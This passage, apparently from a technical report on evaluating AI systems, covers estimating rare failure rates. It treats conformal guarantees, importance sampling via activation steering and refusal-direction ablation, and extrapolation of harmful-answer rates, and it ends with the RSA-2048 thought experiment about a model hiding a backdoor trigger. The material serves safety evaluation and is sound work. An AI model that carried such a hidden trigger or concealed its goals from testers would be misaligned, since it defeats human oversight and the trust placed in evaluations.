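the minimum, over k from 0 to 1, of (1 − α) / (1 − kα) × L(1 − kαs)

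At k = 1 this is L(1 − αs), the length needed for the stricter average guarantee. With smaller values of k, the method sometimes returns an empty range and otherwise a wider one, which is no more useful to a patient. If outcomes follow a bell curve that doesn't depend on the patient's features, ranges with 99.5% coverage are 43% longer than ranges with 95% coverage. For groups as small as 1% of the population, the increase is 78%.

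The proof relies on features never repeating. The patients with the most unusual outcomes, who make up a share s of the population, don't form a permitted group, because the doctor has to define groups by features and not by outcomes. But in an enormous pool of patients drawn from the population, no two patients have exactly the same features. A list of the unusual patients' features therefore picks out exactly those patients, which makes them a permitted group within the pool.

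A distribution-free method must work for every population, including one that consists only of this pool, so it must cover 95% of the unusual patients. If the pool is large enough, a sample from it will almost never contain the same patient twice, so the sample is practically indistinguishable from one drawn from the original population. The method must therefore also cover 95% of the unusual outcomes in the original population, which it can only do with very long ranges.

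An evaluator, unlike the doctor who sees each patient once, can run the same file many times, but those runs bound the failure rate f(x) only for that file. The failure rate given an input is a conditional mean, and *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists several proofs that distribution-free inference on conditional means has similar limits. Barber and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a possible sudden jump at the point of interest. Without an assumption that rules out such jumps, results for tested files support only claims about averages and can't bound the failure rate for any particular untested file.

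### Guarantees for groups named in advance

An evaluator can certify more by naming the groups before the test. They can test each of ten kinds of forgery with 299 clean runs and report ten bounds of 1%. If each bound has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 40%. To keep that chance within 5%, the evaluator can divide the permitted 5% error rate by ten, as with the two bounds for an imperfect judge, and compute each bound at 99.5% confidence. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, raises the requirement to 528 clean runs per kind, or 5,280 in total.

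Conformal methods adjust a system until it meets a target, instead of measuring a fixed system. Suppose the agent gives each request a suspicion score and the company holds every request at or above some threshold. The company has scores for 199 known forgeries and sets the threshold at the second-lowest score. A new forgery from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The company pays the new forgery only if it ranks in the bottom two, which has a 1% chance of happening.

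That guarantee is again an average, so most of the missed forgeries could involve imitation email addresses. The company can set a separate threshold for each kind, but then it needs at least 99 known forgeries of every kind to reach 1%. With fewer, it can meet the guarantee only by holding every request. Separate thresholds also leave it unclear how to treat a request with both an imitation address and altered bank details.

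Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, solve the problem of overlapping groups. They begin with an equivalence. A method has error rate α at every input x exactly when

E[w(X) × (error − α)] = 0 for every function w

where "error" is 1 if the method is wrong and 0 if it is right. If w is never negative, we can think of it as a reweighting that makes some inputs more common and others rarer. Requiring the equation for every w is impossible in practice, so the user chooses a smaller class. If the class contains only constants, the result is the ordinary average guarantee. If it contains a function for each group, equal to 1 inside the group and 0 outside, the guarantee holds in each group. It then also holds for any change in the mix of inputs that the class can express.

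Their method replaces the single threshold with one that varies with the input's features. It uses quantile regression, which estimates the level that a chosen share of values falls below, rather than the mean. The regression includes the new case with a guessed score, so that the procedure treats it exactly like the known cases. For a finite list of groups, the error rate in each group is at most α, however the groups overlap.

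The method may have to be very cautious to achieve this. If the scores vary continuously, the error rate in a group can fall below α by at most

number of groups / ((n + 1) × share of inputs in the group)

where n is the number of known cases. With ten groups, 2,000 known cases and a group that makes up 5% of inputs, this comes to about 10 percentage points. A target of 10% could therefore turn into an actual error rate anywhere between 0% and 10%. Gibbs and colleagues remove this slack by adding some randomness to the method. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that in practice theirs gave prediction sets much larger than optimal, partly because the guarantee is stronger.

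The guarantee also differs from a confidence bound, because its probability averages over the known cases as well as the new one. A company that happens to collect an unrepresentative set of 199 forgeries may have an error rate above the guaranteed one for as long as it uses that threshold.

The number of groups a user can name is limited. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If the groups can divide almost every set of 2n + 2 points like this, a guarantee from n cases is no better than the stricter average. This result requires the guarantee to hold under slightly weaker assumptions about the data. For example, if an evaluator represents each file as a point with 4,096 coordinates, as many text-processing programs do, and wants a guarantee for every group that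 a flat boundary can cut off, a guarantee from 2,000 cases or fewer is no better than the stricter average. A short list of kinds of forgery has a far lower VC dimension.

An evaluator may also want the guarantee to hold for groups that nobody can identify from the input alone, such as requests that really are forged. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows groups that depend on both the input and the correct answer, and lets an input belong partly to a group. The method's error shrinks with the square root of the average number of cases per group, so halving the error takes four times as many cases.

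Calibrating each group separately can make coverage worse when a group is small. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) studied predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. When the calibration used only one fold of the data at a time, separate calibration gave too little coverage in 71% of high-risk subgroups, compared with 44% for a method with only an average guarantee. In one rare subgroup, the predicted ranges shrank to as little as a fifth of the normal width and missed the patients they were meant to cover.

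### The price of group guarantees in language models

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies conformal methods to free text written by language models. The method splits a response into separate claims, scores how likely each one is to be true and deletes those that score below a threshold. The threshold is set using responses that people have checked, so that there is, for example, a 90% probability that no false claim remains.

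This probability is an average over prompts. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered responses were much less likely to be correct when they were about subjects that probably appeared rarely in the model's training data. A reader who asks about an obscure person therefore gets less protection than the stated 90% suggests.

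Cherian and colleagues extend the method of Gibbs and colleagues to give guarantees for groups of questions, such as those from one medical area or one source. But a strict guarantee can leave little of an answer. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. On a set of medical questions, filtering at 90% kept an average of 24% of claims, or 39% after they improved the scores.

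Their method lets the stated probability vary from question to question. For each question, it chooses a level at which it expects to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level to the reader. The reported levels ranged from about 50% to 85% and were calibrated. Within a group, responses with a stated probability between 70% and 80% were free of false claims 70% to 80% of the time. The payment company could similarly publish a separate bound on the failure rate for each kind of forgery. If the bounds were 1% for altered bank details and 12% for imitation addresses, the finance department would know where to put its human reviewers.

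The other way to get a guarantee for each group is to answer fewer questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models that could decline to answer multiple-choice questions when they were uncertain. With a single threshold for all questions, the models exceeded the error budget in up to 47% of trials after a moderate shift in the mix of groups.

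Their alternative arranges the groups in a tree, from all questions at the root down to narrow groups such as hard questions in one subject. Each group gets its own threshold, set with a Bonferroni correction. A question goes first to its narrowest group with a certified threshold. If the model is not confident enough to meet that threshold, the question moves to the next broader group. On one benchmark, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of the two declined to answer anything and the other still slightly exceeded its error budget.

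Salem and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30 examples, because even a perfect score on so few cannot show that the error rate is low. Even 30 is often too few. If all 30 answers in a group are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under an error budget of 10%. If the evaluator corrects for testing five groups, the bound rises to 14%, and the group needs 44 answers, all correct, to stay within the budget.

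Later methods try to improve the tradeoff between reliability within groups and the number of true claims kept. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) makes the threshold depend on features of the prompt and reports better reliability in subgroups. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines the judgements of several models to keep more true claims, but notes that stronger group guarantees usually mean more cautious output.

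### Testing several environments with the same runs

So far, each group has needed its own examples, but an evaluator who only wants to measure a system can sometimes use one run as evidence about several groups. Wu and colleagues work out when this is possible. They call each distribution of inputs an environment and ask how many runs it takes to estimate the average failure rate in all m environments to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

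In the worst case, the number of runs grows in proportion to m/ε². In the proof, each environment has a single input of its own, on which the model fails with a probability slightly above or slightly below one half. An independent coin toss for each environment decides which, so runs in one environment give no information about the others. Telling whether a failure rate is above or below one half takes about 1/ε² runs. Estimating only the highest of the m failure rates is no easier, because the evaluator doesn't know which environment has it. When failures are very rare, each environment needs fewer runs, as the zero-failure bound shows, but unrelated environments still need separate runs.

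Environments that share inputs can require less testing. Suppose two offices of the company receive the same two kinds of forgery. At office A, 80% have altered bank details and 20% have imitation addresses, and at office B the proportions are reversed. Files of the same kind are alike, whichever office receives them. The evaluator runs the agent on 500 files of each kind, and the agent pays on 10 of those with altered bank details and 50 of those with imitation addresses.

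To estimate the failure rate at office A, the evaluator weights each result by its kind's share of cases at office A divided by its share of the test. Altered bank details make up 80% of cases at office A and 50% of the test, so each of those results counts 1.6 times, and each imitation address counts 0.4 times. The estimate is (1.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50) / 1,000, or 3.6%. For office B, the evaluator swaps the two weights and gets an estimate of 8.4% from the same 1,000 runs.

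Large weights make an estimate less reliable, because a few results then decide it. Wu and colleagues measure this with the χ²-divergence between an environment p and the test distribution q:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(z)² / q(z) − 1, summing over all inputs z

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical, and it grows when p often produces inputs that q rarely does. The χ²-radius V of a family of environments is the largest divergence between any environment in the family and q, when the evaluator chooses q to make that maximum as small as possible. A small V means that a single test distribution can serve the whole family well. For the two offices, the best q is half and half, and V = 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 − 1 = 0.36.

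The evaluator draws runs from q, computes the weighted results for each environment, splits them into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. The median stops a few heavily weighted runs from distorting the estimate. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed is of the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

| Environments | V | Cost relative to one environment (1 + V), before the factor log(m/δ) |
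|---|---|---|
| Any number, all identical | 0 | 1 |
| Two offices with 80/20 and 20/80 mixes | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| Any number, each using half of a shared pool of files equally often | at most 1 | at most 2 |
| Ten with no files in common | 9 | 10 |

When the environments have nothing in common, V is m − 1 and the shared test saves no runs, but it can save many when many environments overlap. Suppose 20 offices each receive forgeries from half of a common pool, and the evaluator wants a bound of 1% for every office, with 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold. With the Bonferroni correction, each office needs 597 clean runs. Separate tests would take 11,940 runs in total, but a test on the whole pool needs about 1,200, because half of its runs count for each office.

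Wu and colleagues show that the logarithm of m is unavoidable even when V is at most 1. They also prove that the cost must grow with V, assuming that no environment puts much more weight on extremely rare inputs than the test distribution does. It is not yet known whether this assumption is necessary.

Two practical requirements limit these savings. The evaluator has to know each environment well enough to compute the weights, and Wu and colleagues assume the environments are fully known. The system also has to be the same in every environment. If the offices use different system prompts, the same invoice leads to a different input at each office, so the environments are disjoint even though the documents are identical.

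### When conditions combine

The number of groups grows quickly when several features matter at once. If the evaluator distinguishes ten forgery techniques, five types of document, four languages, three sizes of payment, and new and established suppliers, there are 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 combinations, or cells. To certify a failure rate of at most 1% in every cell, with 95% confidence overall, the evaluator needs 1,004 clean runs per cell, or about 1.2 million in total. At ten cents a run, this costs about $120,000. Most of the increase comes from the number of cells, since the Bonferroni correction only raises the runs needed per cell from 299 to 1,004. Each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cells, so 20 such features alone would produce more than a million.

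As a compromise, evaluators can certify every pair of features, such as French documents with altered bank details, instead of every full combination. This example has 211 pairs, and each run belongs to ten of them. If all cells appear equally often, about 42,000 clean runs are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 1% for every pair. But each pair of a technique and a document type contains 24 cells, so by the formula at the start of this section, a 1% failure rate for the pair allows a failure rate of up to 24% in one cell.

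An evaluator can estimate averages over many combinations of features with relatively few runs. Suppose a request has k yes-or-no features, each present independently with the same unknown probability. The features can combine in 2ᵏ ways, and each of the infinitely many possible values of the probability defines an environment. Wu and colleagues show that the evaluator can estimate the average failure rate in all of these environments with a number of runs that grows only slightly faster than the square root of k. The method works because environments with similar probabilities produce similar requests, but it gives no guarantee for any one combination.

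That result depends on how similar two distributions of inputs are, which an evaluator can study without assuming anything about the model. The usual measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the total variation between the forgeries at a new office and the tested ones is at most 0.5%, the agent's average failure rate there can differ by at most 0.5 percentage points, however it behaves on individual files. If the offices differ only in how common each kind of forgery is, an evaluator who knows the failure rate for each kind can calculate the average for any mix. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same assumption to correct conformal guarantees when the proportions of the groups change.

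The evaluator has to assume something about the model to say anything about a cell with no tests in it. One possible assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar failure rates. If an agent does well on forged invoices for €2,000 and €3,000, it plausibly does well at €2,500. But if its instructions mention an approval limit of €10,000, its behaviour may change abruptly at that amount. Similarity of wording can be a worse guide than similarity of amount, since a genuine invoice and a forged one may differ by a single digit in the account number.

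Another option is to assume that the features contribute separately. For example, French documents might raise the odds of a failure by the same factor whatever the forgery technique. Such a statistical model has 20 unknown numbers instead of 1,200, so the evaluator can estimate it from far fewer runs and predict the failure rate even in cells that have no runs. The prediction will be wrong if a particular combination causes trouble, such as a French delivery note on which the agent can't find the account number. The evaluator can look for such problems by setting aside some cells at random, predicting their failure rates from the other cells and then testing them. Accurate predictions are evidence that the assumption is roughly right for most cells, but they don't rule out a few bad cells that nobody tested.

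## Can failures too rare to appear in a test be estimated?

Suppose an AI service handles 100 million calls a day and fails on one in a million, or about 100 a day. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. By the rule of three, that result would show with 95% confidence only that the service fails at most 30,000 times a day. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

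Aircraft software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that may fail at most about once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even a thousand copies running at once would need more than a century of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. If the only evidence about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, it has only about a one-half chance of running that long again without failing. Likewise, 10,000 clean runs of the payment agent give roughly even odds that the next 10,000 will all be clean.

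Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. For example, if an agent and a separately built checker each miss one forgery in a thousand, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a million. Butler and Finelli rejected this reasoning for aircraft software. Programs by different teams may fail on the same difficult inputs, and confirming that they fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as engineers hoped to avoid.

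*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) named this problem "low-probability estimation" for language models. The evaluator wants to know how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when random sampling would almost never produce an example. A failure can be rare because few inputs lead to it, or because the model seldom produces it even on inputs that can lead to it. Most methods deal with only one of these cases.

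### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the change with weights, as in the shared test for the two offices. For a fixed input, let p(y) be the probability that the system gives output y, and q(y) the probability that an altered version gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if not. Then

failure rate = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y), summing over all outputs y

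The evaluator draws n outputs from the altered version, gives each failure the weight p(y)/q(y), adds up the weights and divides by n.

Suppose the payment agent pays on a certain forged file once in 10,000 runs. The evaluator builds a more careless version that pays half the time, and every output that ends in payment is 5,000 times as likely in this version as in the original. If 480 of 1,000 runs of the careless version end in payment, the estimated rate for the original is 480/1,000 × 1/5,000, or 0.96 in 10,000. The typical error is about 3%. Ordinary sampling would take about ten million runs to be as precise.

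The evaluator only has to compute the probability of each sampled output under the original agent and under the altered version, not list every output that ends in payment. But the altered version has to produce every important kind of failure often enough to appear in the test. Suppose that, in 10,000 runs, the original agent pays immediately 0.6 times on average and pays after writing a long note to the supplier 0.4 times, so the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The careless version pays immediately half the time but writes the note only once in 100,000 runs. In a test of 1,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that no note appears. The estimate is then about 0.6 in 10,000, and nothing in the results suggests that it is too low. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single note, with a weight of 4, raises the estimate to about 40 times the true rate. The method is "unbiased", meaning that its estimates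 are right on average, but here almost every estimate is too low.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They make the unsafe version of the model by activation steering. They record the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add it to the activations while the model writes. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they can blend the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens.

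They tested five open-weight models on the 313 harmful questions in StrongREJECT. For most questions, estimates from 1,000 steered answers agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. They report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers overall. However, this comparison left out questions on which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so it is weak evidence about rates far below one in 10,000. For one question, the method estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling.

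An estimate for a single input is also narrow, because rewording the input can change the failure rate. When another model reworded that question 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, the estimate for the worst version was 1.5 in 1,000. So if the company finds a tiny failure rate on one forged invoice, it may still know little about the failure rate on the same invoice with a slightly different covering email.

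Repeated sampling also multiplies the judge's false alarms. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per question, the judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for 74% of them. But a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of questions even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judges are fallible, and a person would need to read the flagged answers to find out how many of those questions really got a harmful answer.

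Steering requires access to the model's weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead explores rare answers with a random walk that favours extreme ones. According to Angell and colleagues, the paper's experiments measured how readable a small model's stories were, so they don't show how well the approach works for safety failures.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

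Another approach is to measure how close the tested inputs came to a failure and to extend the trend. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the "elicitation probability" of a query, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For the payment agent, this is f(x), the chance that it pays on file x. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among many future queries in four steps:

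1. Estimate f(x) for each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln f(x)).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of a few simple patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

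Suppose 1% of forged files have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 0.1% have one of at least 10⁻⁴. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the share falls tenfold. Here it shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so it would be about 2.67 at 0.01% of files and 1.78 at 0.001%. The worst file in 100,000 would have a chance of about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, of getting paid on a single run. If the second measurement had been 10^(−4.5) instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would be 0.3%. A regression on ten points is steadier than this two-point example, but Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts are still sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

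In the main misuse experiment, the researchers asked Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

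These tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so they don't cover changes in what users ask. Most of them also measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little compute but may differ greatly from the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead, and predicted the worst cases in 70% of a set of 7,725 reworded questions from the other 30%. Their predictions were accurate, but forecasting for a group little more than twice as large is much easier than forecasting for a hundred times as many queries.

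*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the model rather than the forecasting method. It fine-tunes a model so that its highest risk scores lie closer to the forecast line, allowing a change on a task only if it would lower that task's risk. A company could plan better around a model whose risks follow a known line. But a model that fits the line on its training tasks might not fit it on others.

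Evaluators can also estimate a model's rate of rare failures by extrapolating from a less safe model. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri take a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and a version of it with the internal direction associated with refusals removed. They blend the two models' next-token scores in different proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. In their experiments, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rises. If blends with 70%, 80% and 90% of the original complied in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of runs, the forecast for the original would be 0.01%.

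The "30×" in the title refers to a sorting task. The researchers took requests the model hadn't complied with in 100 runs and tried to pick out the ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000. Their method sorted them as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. This result doesn't establish that the estimated rates are accurate, because a method can sort requests correctly even if every rate it estimates is wrong by a factor of ten. The researchers add that the straight line is only a pattern they observed and may not hold elsewhere.

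### Extrapolating from activations

The methods so far rely on examples of the failure, even if only from an altered model, or on measured chances of it. Wu and Hilton wanted a method that could work even when nobody can find an input that causes the failure. They give the example of a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a practically unpredictable number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but anyone can easily estimate how often a random input will produce it, because the outputs behave as if they were random.

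One method uses the model's activations just before it chooses a token. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent, which lets it combine the first part from each run with the second part from every run. The method thus gets n² combinations from n real runs, and it counts how many would produce the unwanted token.

As a simplified example, suppose the payment agent pays only if the file seems urgent and the bank account seems familiar. In 1,000 forged files, five seem urgent and four others have an account that seems familiar, but none has both features. Pairing each file's urgency with each file's account gives a million combinations, of which 5 × 4 = 20 would lead to payment, so the estimate is 20 in a million. This estimate is valid only if the two features are independent. If skilled forgers tend to get both details right, the true rate could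 be much higher. With no payments in 1,000 runs, the sampling bound is 0.3%, which is 150 times the estimate.

Wu and Hilton compared this method with importance sampling on three very small transformers of one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of randomly chosen tokens and came in eight kinds, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. A "failure" meant that the model ranked a particular token highest. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per kind to find the true probability of this happening for each token, and kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had about 65,000 runs to estimate these probabilities. Importance sampling did best and the activation method came second. Both beat ordinary sampling, which almost never produces the failure in that many runs.

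*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same benchmark and criticised how Wu and Hilton had scored the methods. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not know in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. The activation method tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

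Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of the rare event in stages. They start with a population of activations and keep those that come closest to producing the token. They refill the population with slightly changed copies of the survivors, then raise the standard and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth of the population and, after five stages, 40% of the activations produce the token, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or 4 in a million. The copies must remain typical of the model's real activations, which the researchers judge with a fitted statistical distribution. When the fit was poor, the method sometimes gave estimates that were far too low.

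Overall, their estimates were less biased than those of the older activation method but varied more from token to token. Which method scored better depended on the penalty for underestimating. The older method scored better when that penalty was heavy, because its estimates were usually too high. A safety evaluator may prefer estimates that tend to be too high, but cannot treat them as upper bounds, because any one of them could still be too low.

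The same staged search can work without access to the tested model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a second model, whose internals they could access, to turn random numbers into prompts. They then moved in stages towards prompts that made the tested model write extremely long answers. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often this happens in ten open-weight models and in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

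But the probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts generated by a second model, and they change if a different model generates the prompts. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Their method also needs a measure that rises gradually as the model approaches the failure, such as the length of an answer. The payment log records only whether the agent paid, so the company would first have to find a way to measure how close the agent came to paying.

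### Adding up the failures found

An estimate can be too high or too low, but the limits that BEAVER calculates for a single prompt are certain to hold. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree, but they look for harmful branches first and compute only a lower bound. Their program works as follows:

1. Before the search, it compares the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers and finds the direction that separates them.
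2. It expands the unfinished answer that best combines a high probability with activations pointing in the harmful direction.
3. A judge checks each new partial answer. If it is harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and doesn't expand that branch any further.
4. When half of the budget is gone, the program spends the rest on completing promising branches with their most likely next tokens.

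The total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. No complete answer can lie on two of the counted branches, so adding their probabilities counts nothing twice, and the branches that the program never explored can only raise the true figure. The bound is correct even if the search is poor. For example, if the activations point in the wrong direction, the program will find fewer harmful branches and the bound will be lower.

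The argument holds only if a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows. A payment meets this condition because nothing the agent writes next can bring the money back. If the program found three separate ways for the agent to pay on a forged file, with probabilities of 4, 2 and 1 in ten million, the company would know that the probability of such a payment is at least 7 in ten million per run.

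Nazeri and colleagues compared their bounds with ordinary sampling and the Clopper-Pearson interval, allowing each method about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the highest lower bound they found for each prompt and the sampling interval at the same settings.

| Request | Model | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for an authorised user | Phi-4 | 0 to 28.4% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
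| Ingredients of the same explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 4.9% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 9.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 10.0% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The sampling intervals are wide because 1,000 tokens allow few complete answers, only about a dozen for the first request. Sampling never found a harmful answer, so its lower limit was always zero. The search proved that the risk was above zero in nearly every setting, although it found nothing for the first request at the lowest temperature. Still, the true rate for the bank robbery request could be anywhere from 1.3 in a million to 10%, which differ by a factor of about 75,000.

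A higher lower bound also doesn't mean a system is more dangerous. For the bank robbery request, the bound was about 70 times higher at temperature 0.4 than at temperature 1, but the search may just have found more of the harmful branches at the lower temperature. The bounds also depend on how accurately the judge identifies harmful answers. In three of the four experiments, the judge was a list of three forbidden terms, so an answer that mentioned one of them in a warning would count as harmful.

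### Why an upper bound is harder

Each failure an evaluator finds raises the lower bound on the probability of failure, and no later result can reduce that bound. An upper bound also has to cover outputs that nobody has seen. Evaluators can put an upper limit on the total probability of these unseen outputs by taking enough random samples from the real distribution. With fewer samples, they have to make assumptions about the unseen outputs.

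Importance sampling shows how many runs such an assumption can save. Suppose the evaluator runs the careless version of the payment agent 3,000 times on a forged file and it never pays. Its failure rate is then at most about 0.1%. If every output that ends in payment is at least 1,000 times as likely in the careless version as in the original, the original's failure rate is at most about one in a million. Showing this by testing the original directly would take about three million runs. But the evaluator can't check the assumption, because they can compute that ratio only for outputs they have seen, and none of those ended in payment.

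Evaluators can remove the assumption by drawing half of the runs from the original agent. No output can then be more than twice as likely in the original as in the mixture, so the weights stay small. But if n runs produce no failure, the upper bound is about 6/n, twice as high as with ordinary sampling.

Extrapolation has the same weakness, because the fitted line can predict the worst file only if that file follows the same pattern as the tested ones. An agent that pays whenever an invoice contains one particular reference number might have low scores on every file without it, so the line would not predict the failure. Such a failure could arise by accident, or someone could have planted it.

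Even so, it is useful to direct tests towards likely failures, as red-teamers do. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a tool for this purpose called LASER ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively"). It combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most valuable for safety evaluations. Each classifier is a simple formula that turns an embedding, a list of numbers representing a text, into a probability. Judging by its name, LASER probably repeats this process, using the results of each round to choose texts for the next.

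OpenAI's summary presents LASER as a way to identify useful cases but doesn't describe a way to estimate failure rates. In general, an evaluator can get an unbiased estimate of the rate from selected cases only if every case had a known chance of selection above zero. The evaluator can then divide each failure by its chance of selection, which is importance sampling again. If the classifier discards everything that looks safe, the evaluator can't calculate how many of the discarded cases were failures.

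Suppose the payment company has a million past requests and a classifier marks 10,000 of them as suspicious. Investigators read all of these and find 40 on which the agent paid a forger. They also read 10,000 of the other 990,000, chosen at random, and find none. The company now knows of 40 failures. It can also say with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of the unmarked requests were failures, but that still allows for nearly 300 more.

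## Are there conditions that no test can reproduce?

More runs and better searches can uncover rare failures, but only if the evaluator can create the inputs that cause them. Most forged invoices are easy to create, but some other evidence doesn't exist yet, or only the holder of a secret can produce it. If a model's behaviour depends on such evidence, the evaluator can't test how the model will act when it receives it.

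### From forged invoices to future news

An evaluator can forge an invoice in a few minutes by copying a genuine one and changing the account number, then run the agent on it.

A long history is hard to reproduce in a test. Suppose a payment agent becomes less careful with a supplier after six months of friendly emails. To test this, the evaluator could write 200 emails per supplier, with consistent dates, amounts and order numbers. If each email has a 0.1% chance of containing a contradiction, about 18% of the histories will contain at least one, and the agent may react to it. Adding a forged invoice to the end of a real supplier's correspondence takes less work, and it is also what a criminal would do after breaking into the supplier's mailbox. But once the agent does something new, such as asking the supplier a question, somebody has to invent the replies.

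Evaluators can't reproduce some evidence without another organisation's help. For example, a bank can digitally sign a payment confirmation so that anyone can check the signature but only the bank can make a valid one. The evaluator would have to ask the bank for signed test documents.

Nobody can supply true news of events that haven't happened. An evaluator can write an article about the result of next year's election, and a model trained before the election has no sure way to tell whether the article is true. The evaluator can test how the model responds to a report of the result, but not how it responds to the thousands of consistent details that will surround the real result. Similarly, nobody can use today's computers to simulate a future with much more powerful ones, an example from *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a forum post about models that hide their goals.

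A fake article may be good enough for a test because the model can't check whether it is real. But an evaluator can't fake evidence that the model can verify just by examining it.

### The RSA-2048 example

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined a model that behaves badly if its input contains the two large prime factors of RSA-2048 and behaves well otherwise. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge. A computer can check two candidate factors in a fraction of a second by multiplying them, but when Christiano proposed the thought experiment, nobody knew how to find the right ones. The factors' presence in the input is a trigger, meaning a condition under which a model departs from its usual behaviour.

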